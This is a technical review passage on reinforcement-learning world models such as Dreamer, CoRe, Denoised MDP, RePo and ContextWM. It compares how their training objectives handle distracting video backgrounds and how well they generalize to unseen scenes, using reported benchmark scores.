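Predictability can't be the whole explanation, however. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2026) placed natural videos behind six Control Suite tasks, playing the frames either in order or at random. DreamerV3 and three other world models had trouble representing the robot even with the random frames. In a simpler test without rewards, a shape appeared at a random position on a random video background, and the agent's actions changed its form, size and colour. DreamerV3 recorded the shape's position almost exactly,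 although this information was useless for predicting the next frame. After 15 steps of an imagined rollout, its latent state had lost much of the information about the shape's form. So DreamerV3 can also store details it cannot predict, if they help it reconstruct the current frame.

### Weighting the pixels that the policy uses

PSP keeps DreamerV3's decoder but changes how much each pixel counts in the reconstruction loss. It first calculates how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the policy's action. These values are noisy, so a pretrained image model called Segment Anything outlines the objects in the frame, and PSP averages the values within each outline. After rescaling so that the average importance W over the image is 1, the weight on each pixel's error is:

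0.9 × W + 0.1

An error on an object with importance 5 therefore has a weight of 4.6, while an error on a background with importance 0 has a weight of 0.1. The constant is included because an untrained policy can't yet identify what matters. Without it, a bad policy can lead to a bad model, which then keeps the policy from improving.

PSP also penalizes the encoder for storing the agent's last action, which the RSSM already receives directly. On the cheetah task with grids, this penalty alone raised DreamerV3's score from 158 to 324. The object weighting alone raised it to 231, and the two together raised it to 383. Much of the improvement on the grids therefore came from a component well suited to a background that depends on the last action. The gains on driving video are more relevant to camera footage, because the clips did not depend on the agent's actions. With driving video, PSP raised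 the mean score from 244 to 409 on the cheetah and from 174 to 418 on the hopper, though the runs varied a lot. PSP also trained more slowly, at five frames per second compared with 19 for DreamerV3.

### How a pasted background differs from a real one

The robot in these experiments casts no shadow on the street behind it, and no pedestrian walks between the camera and the robot. In a real room, an arm's shadow moves across the table with the arm, so some irrelevant motion depends on the agent's actions. A method that separates the robot from the background by finding what the actions influence could do well on composited video but treat the shadow as part of the robot in real footage. Hutson and colleagues' grids test for a similar problem, but only with artificial pictures.

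In other respects, composited video may be harder than a real workspace. Driving footage changes nearly all of the background in every frame, while the view from a camera fixed above a laboratory bench mostly stays still. The bench view is closer to the indoor scenes that the larger DreamerV3 handled well.

The choice of footage also matters. Zhao and colleagues used four videos, which a model might memorize, while the Atari experiments used 840. The Atari experiments and Hutson and colleagues both used greyscale footage. Li suggests that colour footage may be harder, and a brightly coloured robot does stand out against grey. But Hutson and colleagues suspected that grey footage made the hopper's grey platform hard to outline, and a larger outlining model did better there than a small one.

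The world models in these tests were also small. Those with a reported size had about 12 million parameters or fewer, and in most experiments they were trained for a million steps or less. A larger DreamerV3 succeeded on the tap task where a small one failed, so the results may not hold for models the size of Dreamer 4, which has two billion parameters.

The most important difference is that everything the agent needs to see is still rendered. The cheetah, the ball and the cube have clean edges and move according to the simulator's rules, while the video contains only distractions. These experiments can show that camera footage interferes with learning about a simulated object, but not whether a world model would learn how a real towel folds when a gripper pulls it.

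## Which training objectives keep irrelevant detail out of the model?

The reconstruction loss causes much of the drop in PlaNet's and Dreamer's performance on video backgrounds, but removing that loss isn't enough to fix the problem. The first Dreamer did poorly even on plain backgrounds when Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on rewards alone.

Researchers have tried training the model to pick out the right frame instead of reconstructing it, giving the background its own latent state, keeping only information that helps predict reward, and blanking out the background in the image the decoder has to reconstruct. Each method assumes something about what makes a detail irrelevant, and works badly where that assumption is false.

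### Picking out the right frame

A contrastive objective follows from the reconstruction term in a few lines, as Hafner and colleagues showed in an appendix to the first Dreamer paper. Write x for the image and s for the whole latent state. The reconstruction term is the average of ln p(x | s). Subtracting ln p(x), the log-probability of the image overall, makes no difference to training, because the recorded images are fixed. By Bayes' rule, p(x | s) / p(x) = p(s | x) / p(s), so:

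E[ ln p(x | s) − ln p(x) ] = E[ ln p(s | x) − ln p(s) ]

The left side needs a decoder that turns a latent state into an image. The right side needs only a network that takes an image and assigns probabilities to latent states. The remaining difficulty is p(s), which the model can estimate by averaging p(s | x′) over the K images x′ in a training batch, including the true one:

E[ ln p(s | x) − ln( (1/K) Σ p(s | x′) ) ]

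This is a form of *InfoNCE*, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. Training raises the score for pairing the latent state with its own image and lowers the scores for pairing it with the others. Suppose the true image scores 7 and three other candidates score 1 each. The model then assigns the true image a probability of 0.7, and the objective equals ln(4 × 0.7), or 1.03 nats. A probability of 1 would give ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

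The *mutual information* between latent state and image is the average number of nats that one reveals about the other. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that InfoNCE is a lower bound on it. The objective can't exceed ln K, where K is the number of candidate images. The average over candidates includes the true image, so p(s | x) can be at most K times that average. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is ln 1024, about 6.9 nats or exactly 10 bits, which is just enough to identify one image out of 1,024.

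In the earlier pixel-count example, the moving background accounted for 61 nats of the reconstruction loss, while drawing the ball in the right place reduced the loss by 12. Under a contrastive objective with 1,024 candidates, no detail can reduce the loss by more than 6.9 nats, however much of the picture it covers. This removes the background's advantage in size but doesn't favor the ball. If the background alone identifies the frame, the encoder can achieve the full 6.9-nat reduction while ignoring the ball, much as Misra and colleagues' contrastive encoder probably did with the drifting diamonds.

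The ceiling may matter more for measuring information than for learning. Poole and colleagues note that the best scoring function is the same for any number of candidates. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues corrected InfoNCE so that it estimated mutual information accurately, but the representations it learned were no better for later tasks (*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, 2025). They concluded that the representations are useful because the model learns ratios such as p(x | s) / p(x), not because it estimates the information correctly.

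### A contrastive RSSM

Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues built an RSSM around this objective in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels Using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (2021). Their agent, CoRe, trains on batches of 32 sequences of 32 frames, which gives the 1,024 candidates. It predicts the encoder's output for the next image and then must match each prediction to the right frame and each frame to the right prediction.

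CoRe makes this prediction from the prior, before the image arrives. Dreamer's decoder works from the posterior, which already contains information from the image, so its reconstruction term does not test forecasting. Unlike Dreamer, CoRe trains its policy with the model-free algorithm SAC on latent states from real experience, so its scores are evidence about learning representations from images, not about learning from imagined rollouts.

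On the medium setting of the Distracting Control Suite, where the background, colours and camera all change, CoRe averaged 480 over six tasks after 500,000 steps and 684 after a million. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced its contrastive loss with reconstruction, the average after 500,000 steps was 147. That was worse than using no image objective at all, since a version that only modelled latent dynamics averaged 244. A recurrent agent with the contrastive loss but no dynamics model averaged 232, so the contrastive loss wasn't enough by itself.

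CoRe's objective assumes that whatever distinguishes a frame from the other candidates is useful for the task. To test the choice of candidates, Srivastava and colleagues took all the incorrect ones from the same episode as the correct one. Scores stayed about the same or improved on every task except the reacher, where an arm has to touch a target that stays in one place for the whole episode. The target's position doesn't help distinguish frames within an episode, so training tends to remove it, and the policy can't find the target. Including candidates from other episodes encourages the encoder to keep the target's position, along with anything else that differs between episodes, such as the wallpaper.

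InfoNCE may also treat some correct candidates as wrong. Sun and colleagues point out that an untrained cheetah can stay stuck in one pose for several steps. The frames then show the same situation, but InfoNCE trains the encoder to tell them apart. They also argue that InfoNCE conflicts with the KL term just as reconstruction does.

Their agent, MInCo, therefore uses no wrong candidates. It makes two copies of each image, shifts each copy slightly at random, and learns to predict the encoder's output for one from the encoder's output for the other. During each update it treats the target output as a constant, which helps prevent collapse, where the encoder gives every image nearly the same representation. MInCo also gradually increases the weight on predicting the dynamics, since the image objective would otherwise dominate. Sun and colleagues report that it beat earlier world-model agents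 on moving backgrounds. Dropping the wrong candidates doesn't guarantee success, though, since Li's third agent also had none and failed to learn with video backgrounds.

### Sorting images into clusters

*DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) compares the encoder's output for each image with a set of learned reference vectors, called *prototypes*, instead of comparing individual images with each other. A balancing step spreads the images in a batch evenly over the prototypes, so the encoder can't put them all in one cluster. The model is trained to predict from the RSSM's latent state which prototypes the current image matches, rather than to reconstruct its pixels, and a randomly shifted copy of the image has to produce the same matches.

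Deng and colleagues tested DreamerPro on six tasks with driving clips as backgrounds, using different clips for training and testing. After a million steps, it had an average score of 562, compared with 453 for TPC, an earlier contrastive world model, and 62 for Dreamer. The method assumes that frames that are alike for the task will fall into the same cluster, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. DreamerPro failed on Hutson and colleagues' predictable grids.

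On plain backgrounds, the first Dreamer solved only about half of its 20 tasks with a contrastive objective, and it did better on most of them with reconstruction. Deng and colleagues found that TPC, which is also contrastive, averaged 625 on six plain tasks, where Dreamer averaged 774. The gap was much larger on the running walker, at 222 against 737. But DreamerPro, which has no decoder either, averaged 857. The lower scores therefore seem to come from particular objectives, not from the lack of a decoder.

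Hauri and Zenke (2026) note in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier decoder-free agents did worse than Dreamer on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Their own agent, which predicts a continuous, deterministic representation of the image, matched Dreamer there. Two other papers also describe decoder-free agents. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains a transformer to predict the encoder's next output, and *R2-Dreamer* (2026) reduces redundancy in the representation so that it doesn't need shifted or cropped copies of the images.

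### A separate latent state for the background

Instead of discarding the background, a model can store it somewhere the policy doesn't look. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, classify what an agent sees by whether its actions can influence it and whether it affects the reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible:

| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
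|---|---|---|
| The agent can influence it | The curtain | A bird that the moving curtain scares away |
| The agent can't influence it | The weather | A plane in the distance |

Dreamer stores all of this in a single latent state. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), a 2021 modification of Dreamer, uses separate latent states for signal and noise. Each produces its own image, and a learned mask combines the two pixel by pixel. The signal state has to predict the reward. The noise state has to be useless for predicting the reward while reconstructing as much of the image as it can, so that it can hold the scenery in place of the signal state.

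TIA assumes that the task and the scenery occupy different pixels and move independently. A shaky camera breaks this assumption because it moves both at once, so no mask can separate them. Wang, Du and colleagues also found that TIA failed on the reacher task with a video background, where nothing prevented the noise state from capturing the arm.

Their own model, Denoised MDP, divides the latent state by how its parts change instead of where they appear in the picture:

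- x′ depends on x and the action
- y′ depends only on y
- z′ can depend on everything, including the action
- reward = r(x) + r(y)

The policy receives only x. The agent can't influence y, and z doesn't affect the reward. These rules don't settle the matter, because a model that puts everything into x also satisfies them. Denoised MDP therefore makes information in x more expensive:

loss = reconstruction loss + α[ KLₓ + β(KL_y + KL_z) ], with 0 < β ≤ 1

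With β = 0.25, for example, a detail that adds four nats to the KL adds 4α to the loss if it is stored in x but only α if it is stored in y, so training tends to move passing traffic into y. The robot is harder to move there because y doesn't receive the actions and so predicts the robot's movements badly, which raises its KL. Wang, Du and colleagues left out z in most of their experiments because it slowed training and sometimes lowered scores.

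Denoised MDP averaged 598 on three Control Suite tasks with natural video backgrounds, compared with 407 for TIA and 228 for Dreamer. On plain backgrounds, Dreamer was slightly ahead, at 849 against 801. When the camera also shook, Denoised MDP fell to 254, which was still above TIA and Dreamer but below CURL, a model-free contrastive agent that scored 390. CURL trains on randomly cropped images, and a random crop looks much like a small camera movement. Wang, Du and colleagues point out that this effectively builds prior knowledge of the disturbance into CURL's training.

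In a more elaborate test, a simulated robot arm had to press a button that turned a television screen green. The television played natural video, the lights flickered and the camera shook. The agent needed to know how green the screen was, but not what was playing on it. Denoised MDP kept the arm, the button and the greenness in x, and put the video content and the camera movement in y. TIA didn't separate any of the noise.

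### When the distraction looks like the robot

In *AD3*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) consider a harder case than moving traffic, which looks nothing like a simulated cheetah. The picture contains a second robot that has the same shape as the first but moves independently of the agent's actions. Physical workplaces have similar distractions, such as another robot arm at the next bench.

TIA performs poorly here because its noise state is meant to account for most of the image, but the second robot covers only a small part of it. TIA's two states can also swap roles. According to Wang, Wan and colleagues, Denoised MDP's division of the state doesn't distinguish the two robots well enough either. Appearance doesn't show which robot matters, so the model has to use the actions to tell them apart.

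AD3 keeps another robot's movements out of the policy's world model by inferring that robot's actions. One network takes two successive latent states and the agent's own action, and outputs a code for the change that the action doesn't explain. A second network predicts the second state from the first state, the action and this code. The code is limited to a small set of categories, since a larger one would let the first network copy the second state into it. AD3 then trains one world model on the agent's actions and another on the inferred codes, and the policy uses only the first.

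Wang, Wan and colleagues report that AD3 performed better than earlier methods with both video backgrounds and second robots. When they supplied the second robot's true actions, AD3 separated the relevant and irrelevant parts of the scene almost perfectly, which suggests that the main difficulty is inferring those actions. AD3 also assumes that these parts evolve independently, which would be false if the second robot stopped to avoid the first.

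### A pedestrian crossing the road

Treating everything the agent can't control as background is unsafe, because some of it can affect which action is best. Suppose a self-driving car at a crossing receives a reward of 0 for waiting, 1 for driving on when the road is clear, and −100 for driving on when someone is crossing. The car doesn't control where the pedestrian walks, but its best action depends entirely on whether the pedestrian is there.

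Sunshine that added 1 to the reward whatever the car did would raise the rewards for waiting and driving equally, so the car could ignore it. Denoised MDP's formula r(x) + r(y) allows for this distinction, and Wang, Du and colleagues make the same point with traffic lights. But the pedestrian's effect depends on what the car does, so a model that fits the rewards correctly has to keep the pedestrian in x. Training could still put the pedestrian in y, because the objective penalizes information in y less than in x, and recordings of a careful driver may contain no collisions from which to learn their effect on the reward.

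The reacher task gives some evidence of the problem, because the arm's actions don't move the target. With all three disturbances, Freed and colleagues report scores of 332 for DreamerV3, 340 for CoRe and 930 for VIBES. They suspect that many methods favour whatever the agent moves and under-represent the target. For CoRe, an equally good explanation is that the target stays still within each episode.

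CoRe and MInCo both include a training term for predicting the agent's action from successive latent states. This term helps the encoder learn to represent the robot, but it doesn't encourage the encoder to represent a pedestrian, whose movement doesn't help predict the action. Misra and colleagues found that an encoder trained this way did best in their experiments, but the reward in those experiments depended only on things the agent could affect.

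### Keeping only what predicts reward

Other methods let the reward decide what is relevant. Zhu, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, remove Dreamer's decoder and limit how much information the latent state can take from the images:

maximize Σₜ E[ ln p(rₜ | sₜ) ], subject to Σₜ KL( posterior ‖ prior ) ≤ ε

RePo trains the model to predict reward while limiting the KL divergence between its state estimates before and after seeing each frame to ε nats. The reward and KL terms already appear in PlaNet's objective. A television programme behind the robot is hard to forecast, so storing it uses up many of the ε nats. If the programme doesn't help predict the reward, the model does better to use them for something else. RePo enforces the limit by adjusting the weight on the KL term during training. Performance on the walking robot fell when Zhu and colleagues removed either the limit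 or KL balancing.

RePo learned faster and scored higher than Dreamer, TIA and Denoised MDP on six simulated tasks with video backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues also trained it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts, and Dreamer never did.

Like value equivalence, this objective provides little training signal when reward is rare. If every recorded reward is zero, a latent state that never changes satisfies it perfectly.

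*Bisimulation* defines relevance more exactly. Two situations are bisimilar if every action leads to the same rewards in both and to the same probabilities of reaching each group of bisimilar situations. For example, two situations with a cheetah in the same pose are bisimilar even if a bus passes behind it in one and a bicycle in the other. A model can treat them as the same without losing any information required for the task.

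Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a model-free agent, turns this definition into a distance. It trains the encoder so that any two latent states satisfy approximately:

‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖ = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ · W(next state of i, next state of j)

W is the distance between the two predicted distributions of the next latent state. If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, W is 0.4 and γ is 0.99, the latent states should be |0.8 − 0.5| + 0.99 × 0.4 ≈ 0.70 apart. If two images show the same pose, one in front of a bus and the other in front of a bicycle, the distance should be zero. It should also be zero for every pair of images if the agent has never received a reward, so DBC has the same weakness as RePo.

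Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy the definition of bisimulation even if it treats every situation as different, so something else has to push the encoder to merge situations. Wang, Du and colleagues add that practical versions generally compare situations only under the agent's current policy, so they lose the original guarantee.

VIBES uses bisimulation without computing distances between pairs of images. Its objective compares two predictions of the next latent state:

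E[ ln p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − ln p*(sₜ | all earlier images, latent states and actions) + ln p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first prediction uses only the previous latent state and action. The second comes from a separate network, p*, that receives the full history. If p* does better, the latent state has lost information needed for the prediction, and the objective falls. Freed and colleagues proved that the best solutions group situations by bisimulation if an exact solution exists and the training data cover every case. The objective doesn't penalize extra detail, so VIBES limits how much information the latent state can hold by adding a fixed amount of noise to it.

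Training without p* lowered the average on the Distracting Control Suite from 701 to 606. Two of the six runs without p* failed to learn to turn a tap in front of indoor scenes. An earlier bisimulation agent, the hybrid RSSM (HRSSM) of 2024, also hides parts of the images during training and has the model fill in their latent representation. It averaged 599 on the same suite in Freed and colleagues' tests.

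Every reward-based method produces a model for one task. A robot trained to lift the cube may discard information about the tap, and then has to relearn which visual details matter when its task changes. Freed and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and contrast such task-specific models with large models such as Dreamer 4, which keep more information but need far more data and computation.

### Changing what the decoder has to draw

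Kim and colleagues keep Dreamer's decoder but blank out everything in its target image except the relevant objects. A person names those objects, and either the simulator or a pretrained segmentation model outlines them. In the pixel-count example, this would cut the background's 61 nats to almost nothing, so the ball would account for nearly all of the remaining loss.

A segmentation model sometimes misses an object, and the blank target would train the decoder to leave that object out. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding from the loss any pixels where the mask is probably wrong. They report better final performance than earlier methods on simulated control and manipulation tasks with distractions. The benefit was largest when rewards were sparse, which makes sense because a mask provides a training signal even when there is no reward.

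The method depends on a person correctly listing what matters for the task. If the list for a driving task contains only lanes and vehicles, the model can leave out pedestrians. Policy-shaped prediction needs no such list, but it relies on the policy to determine which details matter.

A model may not need to be given a mask. Srivastava and colleagues added a small network to CoRe that could darken any pixel before the encoder received it. Without labels, the network learned to remove moving backgrounds and keep a tiny ball and cup. Adding it didn't change the scores, which suggests that CoRe's encoder was already ignoring the background.

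### How large are the gains?

The table gives average scores for each method and for a reconstructing agent in the same test. CoRe is compared with its own architecture trained with a reconstruction loss, and the other methods are compared with a version of Dreamer. Scores are comparable only within a row or between rows that use the same test.

| Agent | Test | Reconstructing agent | This agent |
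|---|---|---|---|
| CoRe | 6 tasks; video, colour and camera changes, medium setting; 500,000 steps | 147 | 480 |
| DreamerPro | 6 tasks; unseen driving clips; 1 million steps | 62 | 562 |
| TIA | 3 tasks; natural video | 228 | 407 |
| Denoised MDP | 3 tasks; natural video | 228 | 598 |
| DBC | 6 tasks; video, colour and camera changes; 500,000 steps | 277 | 68 |
| HRSSM | as for DBC | 277 | 599 |
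| VIBES | as for DBC | 277 | 701 |
| RePo | Physical TurtleBot; 15,000 steps | 0% | 62.5% |

The choice of footage can matter as much as the method. DBC originally averaged 472 over five tasks with driving clips. When Srivastava and colleagues ran its published code with two videos from another collection, it averaged 193 on the same tasks. Difficulty settings also differ. SAC with cropping scores 89 in the medium setting used for CoRe but 270 in Freed and colleagues' comparison, so CoRe's 480 and VIBES's 701 cannot be compared directly.

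The gains over Dreamer also don't appear in every test. On the tap task with still indoor backgrounds, Freed and colleagues list scores of 47 for TIA, 71 for Denoised MDP, 92 for RePo and 278 for HRSSM, all copied from the HRSSM paper. The larger DreamerV3, which reconstructs every image, scored 851. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the TIA and HRSSM models had slightly more parameters than DreamerV3. Differences in training may explain part of it, since Zhu and colleagues had found that RePo learned the same task well.

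## Does a model carry over to scenes it was not trained on?

A better training objective can stop a model from encoding passing traffic in its latent state, but the model can't learn from that objective which facts about its training scene would also hold in other scenes.

Suppose a camera looks down on a table where each command moves a robot's gripper one centimetre, which is five pixels in the image. A model could learn that a command moves the gripper five pixels, or that it moves the gripper one centimetre and that a centimetre is five pixels at this camera height. Both rules predict the same frames, so the training loss does not favour the second. If someone then lowers the camera until a centimetre covers ten pixels, the first rule is wrong at every step. Recordings from many camera heights would have shown the problem, because the first rule would have had a high loss on most of them.

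The same applies to anything that never varies during training, such as the friction of the table or the colour of the wall. A decoder that has memorized one room's background would still draw it in another room. An instance-level model can therefore predict its training environment almost perfectly without distinguishing features specific to that environment from general ones.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) treat environments as random draws from a distribution. The agent trains on n of them, and its generalization is its expected score on others from the same distribution. An instance-level model trains on only one environment (n = 1). Generalizing gets easier as n grows and harder as the environments vary more.

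### New levels from the same program

Anand and colleagues measured how the number of training levels affects MuZero on ProcGen's 16 games, which have randomly generated levels. They trained agents on 10, 100, 500 or an unlimited number of levels per game, for 30 million frames each, and tested them on new levels. They also added three training objectives to MuZero: one reconstructs the image, one is contrastive, and one predicts the representation of future frames. Scores are scaled so that 0 is each game's minimum and 1 is its maximum.

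| Training levels | MuZero, training levels | MuZero, new levels | With reconstruction, new levels | With contrastive objective, new levels | With representation prediction, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

MuZero's score on its training levels hardly changes from row to row, so a good training score is no evidence that an agent will do well on new levels. When trained on ten levels, MuZero scored about 10% as much on new levels as on its training levels. With 500 training levels, this rose to about 70%. The extra objectives made little difference with ten levels but helped considerably with 100 or more. Most of the small differences between objectives are unreliable, because the rows for 10 and 100 levels come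 from a single run each.

Using a world model also improved performance on new levels, so world models were not especially brittle in this test. After training on 500 levels, a model-free version of MuZero with the same network scored 0.36 on new ones. Adding a learned model without planning raised the score to 0.45, and the full agent, which also plans, scored 0.50.

Reconstruction helped here, even though it does so much harm with video backgrounds. ProcGen's images are rendered, though, and Anand and colleagues also changed the loss. They added the largest error on any single colour value to the average error, so that getting a small object wrong was penalised even when the background was accurate. In the game Chaser, the model with reconstruction could predict the character's position several steps ahead, while plain MuZero's latent state encoded it precisely only for the current step.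 Anand and colleagues found this surprising because, according to value equivalence theory, a model needs only what affects reward. Perhaps reward alone is too weak a signal for a model to learn even that much when levels vary. Better predictions did not always raise the score. Chaser's score on new levels was 0.24 with or without reconstruction, while each of the other two objectives raised it to 0.89.

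New tasks were harder than new levels. Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or turning a dial. After learning ten of them from images, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on those tasks but in only 26.5% on tasks it had not seen. After training on 45 tasks, the success rates were 77.2% and 17.7%. With another 10 million steps of practice on the new tasks, success on them rose to 94.1% for agents first trained on ten tasks and 76.7% for those first trained on 45, and the agents learned faster than agents starting from scratch. Some knowledge had carried over, but not enough to use without further training. The low initial scores aren't entirely due to the model, because an agent also has to discover what the new task rewards.

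### Borrowing an encoder trained on other images

Collecting experience in hundreds of environments takes a lot of resources, so a natural shortcut is to use a vision network already trained on a large and varied set of images. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. They replaced most of each agent's encoder with a pre-trained network and froze its weights, so only a single linear layer after it could adapt to the task. The networks included CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and VC-1, which is intended for robots and other embodied agents.

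The ten simulated tasks came from the Control Suite, from a robot-arm benchmark called ManiSkill2, and from a game of picking up objects in 3D rooms. During training, Schneider and colleagues varied features such as the colours, shapes and sizes of objects. They held back about 20% of the variations on most tasks to test the agents under unfamiliar conditions. Control Suite agents trained for 3 million steps and the others for 5 million.

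Agents that learned their encoder from scratch usually needed no more experience than those with pre-trained networks, and often needed less. They also did better under the unfamiliar conditions. VC-1 was the only pre-trained network that did well on both the Control Suite and ManiSkill2. The ManiSkill2 comparison is less informative, though, because every agent scored low on the held-out variations.

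The visual difference between photographs and simulator frames can't fully explain these results. To check this, Schneider and colleagues also trained an encoder and decoder on images from the tasks themselves, then froze the encoder. It still did worse than learning from scratch.

They suspected that the frozen networks left out information about reward, or stored it in a form that was hard to use. On a pendulum swing-up task, they compared each world model's prediction errors with the agents' scores. Reward error correlated with score at −0.66, while error in predicting the next latent state correlated at only −0.22, which was not statistically significant. Babaeizadeh and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on the running cheetah, where image error closely tracked the score and reward error did not. But they measured error in predicted images rather than in latent states. A latent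 state that contains little information is easy to predict, so errors in different latent spaces are hard to compare.

Schneider and colleagues sorted the networks into groups to find out what helped under unfamiliar conditions. Varied training data and the network's architecture mattered most. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, generally did better than other designs. Training with language made little difference, and training on sequences of frames helped on some tasks. The comparison used existing networks that differed in several ways at once, so it can't cleanly separate the effects of data and architecture. Schneider and colleagues suggest that data may matter more, since a version of CLIP without a transformer did about as well as the versions with one.

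These results apply to frozen encoders paired with a dynamics model trained from scratch. *Back to the Features* (2025) also freezes DINOv2, but pre-trains the dynamics model on more than 60 million videos. It reports that this pre-training helps with planning after the model is trained further on data that includes actions.

### Learning dynamics from video without actions

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Pre-Training from Videos*, had already tried pre-training the dynamics of a Dreamer-style model. Their method, APV, has to deal with the fact that a video doesn't record the actions behind it. It therefore uses two RSSMs, one on top of the other:

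- Lower model, without actions: zₜ ∼ q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ)
- Upper model, with actions: sₜ ∼ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The lower model learns from video by reconstructing frames and predicting its own next latent state. When the agent begins a task, the upper model takes the lower model's latent state and the agent's actions as input and learns to predict rewards. Both models continue to train, but imagined rollouts use only the upper model.

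APV also gives the agent an exploration bonus for trying unfamiliar sequences of movement. It averages the lower model's latent states over five steps and compares the result with other stretches of recorded experience. The bonus grows with a stretch's distance from its neighbours.

Seo and colleagues pre-trained APV on 4,950 videos from RLBench, another simulator of robot-arm tasks. The videos showed ten demonstrations of each of 99 tasks, filmed from five virtual cameras. They then trained the agent on six Meta-World tasks for 250,000 steps each, with eight runs per task. APV succeeded in 95.4% of attempts overall, compared with 67.9% for DreamerV2. On a lever-pulling task, APV succeeded more than 60% of the time, while DreamerV2 failed completely.

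Pre-training on the videos explains only part of that difference, because the exploration bonus also improved results on its own. Pre-training alone raised success by more than ten percentage points from early in training. With neither, the two-layer model did about as well as DreamerV2, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the difference.

The architecture helped preserve what the model had learned from video. When Seo and colleagues instead loaded the pre-trained weights into an ordinary action-conditioned model, it did little better than DreamerV2, apparently because further training quickly overwrote the useful knowledge. Transferring only the image encoder and decoder also worked less well than transferring the whole lower model, so APV had learned something useful about how scenes change as well as how they look.

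RLBench videos helped even with Control Suite tasks in which simulated robots walk or hop, although the robots look and move quite differently. Videos of a three-legged walking robot helped more. For the arm tasks, adding 100 Meta-World videos to the RLBench set made almost no difference when the lower model could keep learning, but helped a lot when Seo and colleagues froze its image encoder. A model that can keep learning seems to depend less on how closely its pre-training videos resemble the task.

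### Blurred predictions from real clips

Seo and colleagues also trained the model on 159,000 clips from Something-Something-V2, a collection of short, real videos of people handling everyday objects, such as pushing a cup across a table. The model underfitted severely, meaning it could not predict even its training clips well, and the future frames it generated were blurred.

Seo and colleagues then trained the model on a subset of 1,500 clips. The underfitting disappeared, but the agent struggled to beat one with no pre-training. They suggested that the subset was too small, or that clips filmed from a person's viewpoint were too different from outside views of a robot. They listed their reliance on simulated video as a limitation.

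The variety of backgrounds may explain the underfitting, since the latent state had to encode each clip's tablecloth and wallpaper as well as the hand's movement. RLBench's videos cover 99 tasks, but one program rendered them all in a similar style.

### Giving the decoder a picture of the scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training Contextualized World Models with In-the-wild Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem directly. Their model, ContextWM, gives the decoder one frame chosen at random from the same clip, so the latent state doesn't need to describe the scenery. With c for that frame, the pre-training loss is:

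Σₜ E[ −ln p(xₜ | zₜ, c) + KL( q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) ) ]

The decoder receives c, but the networks that infer and predict zₜ do not. Storing a tablecloth's pattern in zₜ would now add to the KL term without improving the reconstruction much, since c already contains the pattern. The hand's movement is still worth storing because a single frame doesn't contain it.

A separate encoder processes the context frame and passes its features to the decoder at two resolutions. The decoder uses *cross-attention*, which lets each part of the image it is generating take information from any part of the context frame. For example, if a cup has moved from left to right since the context frame, the decoder can copy its appearance from the old position. On most of the Meta-World tasks, where the camera and background are still, Wu and colleagues blanked out random patches of the context frame so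 that the decoder couldn't simply copy it.

The design creates a risk for control because the policy receives only the latent state. A drawer that hasn't moved yet looks like scenery, so the model might rely on the context frame for its position and omit it from the latent state. CoRe could lose the reacher's stationary target in much the same way. ContextWM uses reward prediction to counteract this. It has the same two-layer structure and exploration bonus as APV, but predicts the task's reward both with and without the bonus. The bonus changes throughout training, so predicting the reward without it provides a steadier training signal for keeping whatever the task depends on.

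Wu and colleagues pre-trained ContextWM on about 162,000 Something-Something-V2 clips and compared it with a plain model like APV's. Both had a larger encoder and decoder than the original APV. ContextWM learned faster on five of the six Meta-World tasks, and neither model solved the dial task. Pre-training significantly improved ContextWM's results but seldom helped the plain model, whose advantage over DreamerV2 came mainly from the exploration bonus. A larger encoder was therefore not enough to make the real clips useful on these tasks.

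The gains extended to quite different simulations. Pre-training on clips of hands moving household objects helped ContextWM make simulated robots run and stand in DMC Remastered, a version of the Control Suite with new textures, colours and lighting in every episode. It also helped in CARLA, a driving simulator, although the plain model benefited too and ContextWM's advantage was small. Wu and colleagues suggest the advantage was small because one frame doesn't show enough of the scene when the camera is on a moving car.

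ContextWM also separates what stays still from what moves, which doesn't always separate irrelevant details from relevant ones. For example, a television playing behind the robot would be irrelevant, but its picture would change throughout the clip, so the latent state would still have to encode it instead of leaving it to the context frame.

### More video is not always better

With ContextWM, 1,500 clips worked almost as well as the full set, so the size of Seo and colleagues' subset probably wasn't the main reason it failed. Wu and colleagues attribute the small difference to the collection covering only 174 kinds of action. More clips add more kitchens and tablecloths but few new kinds of movement.

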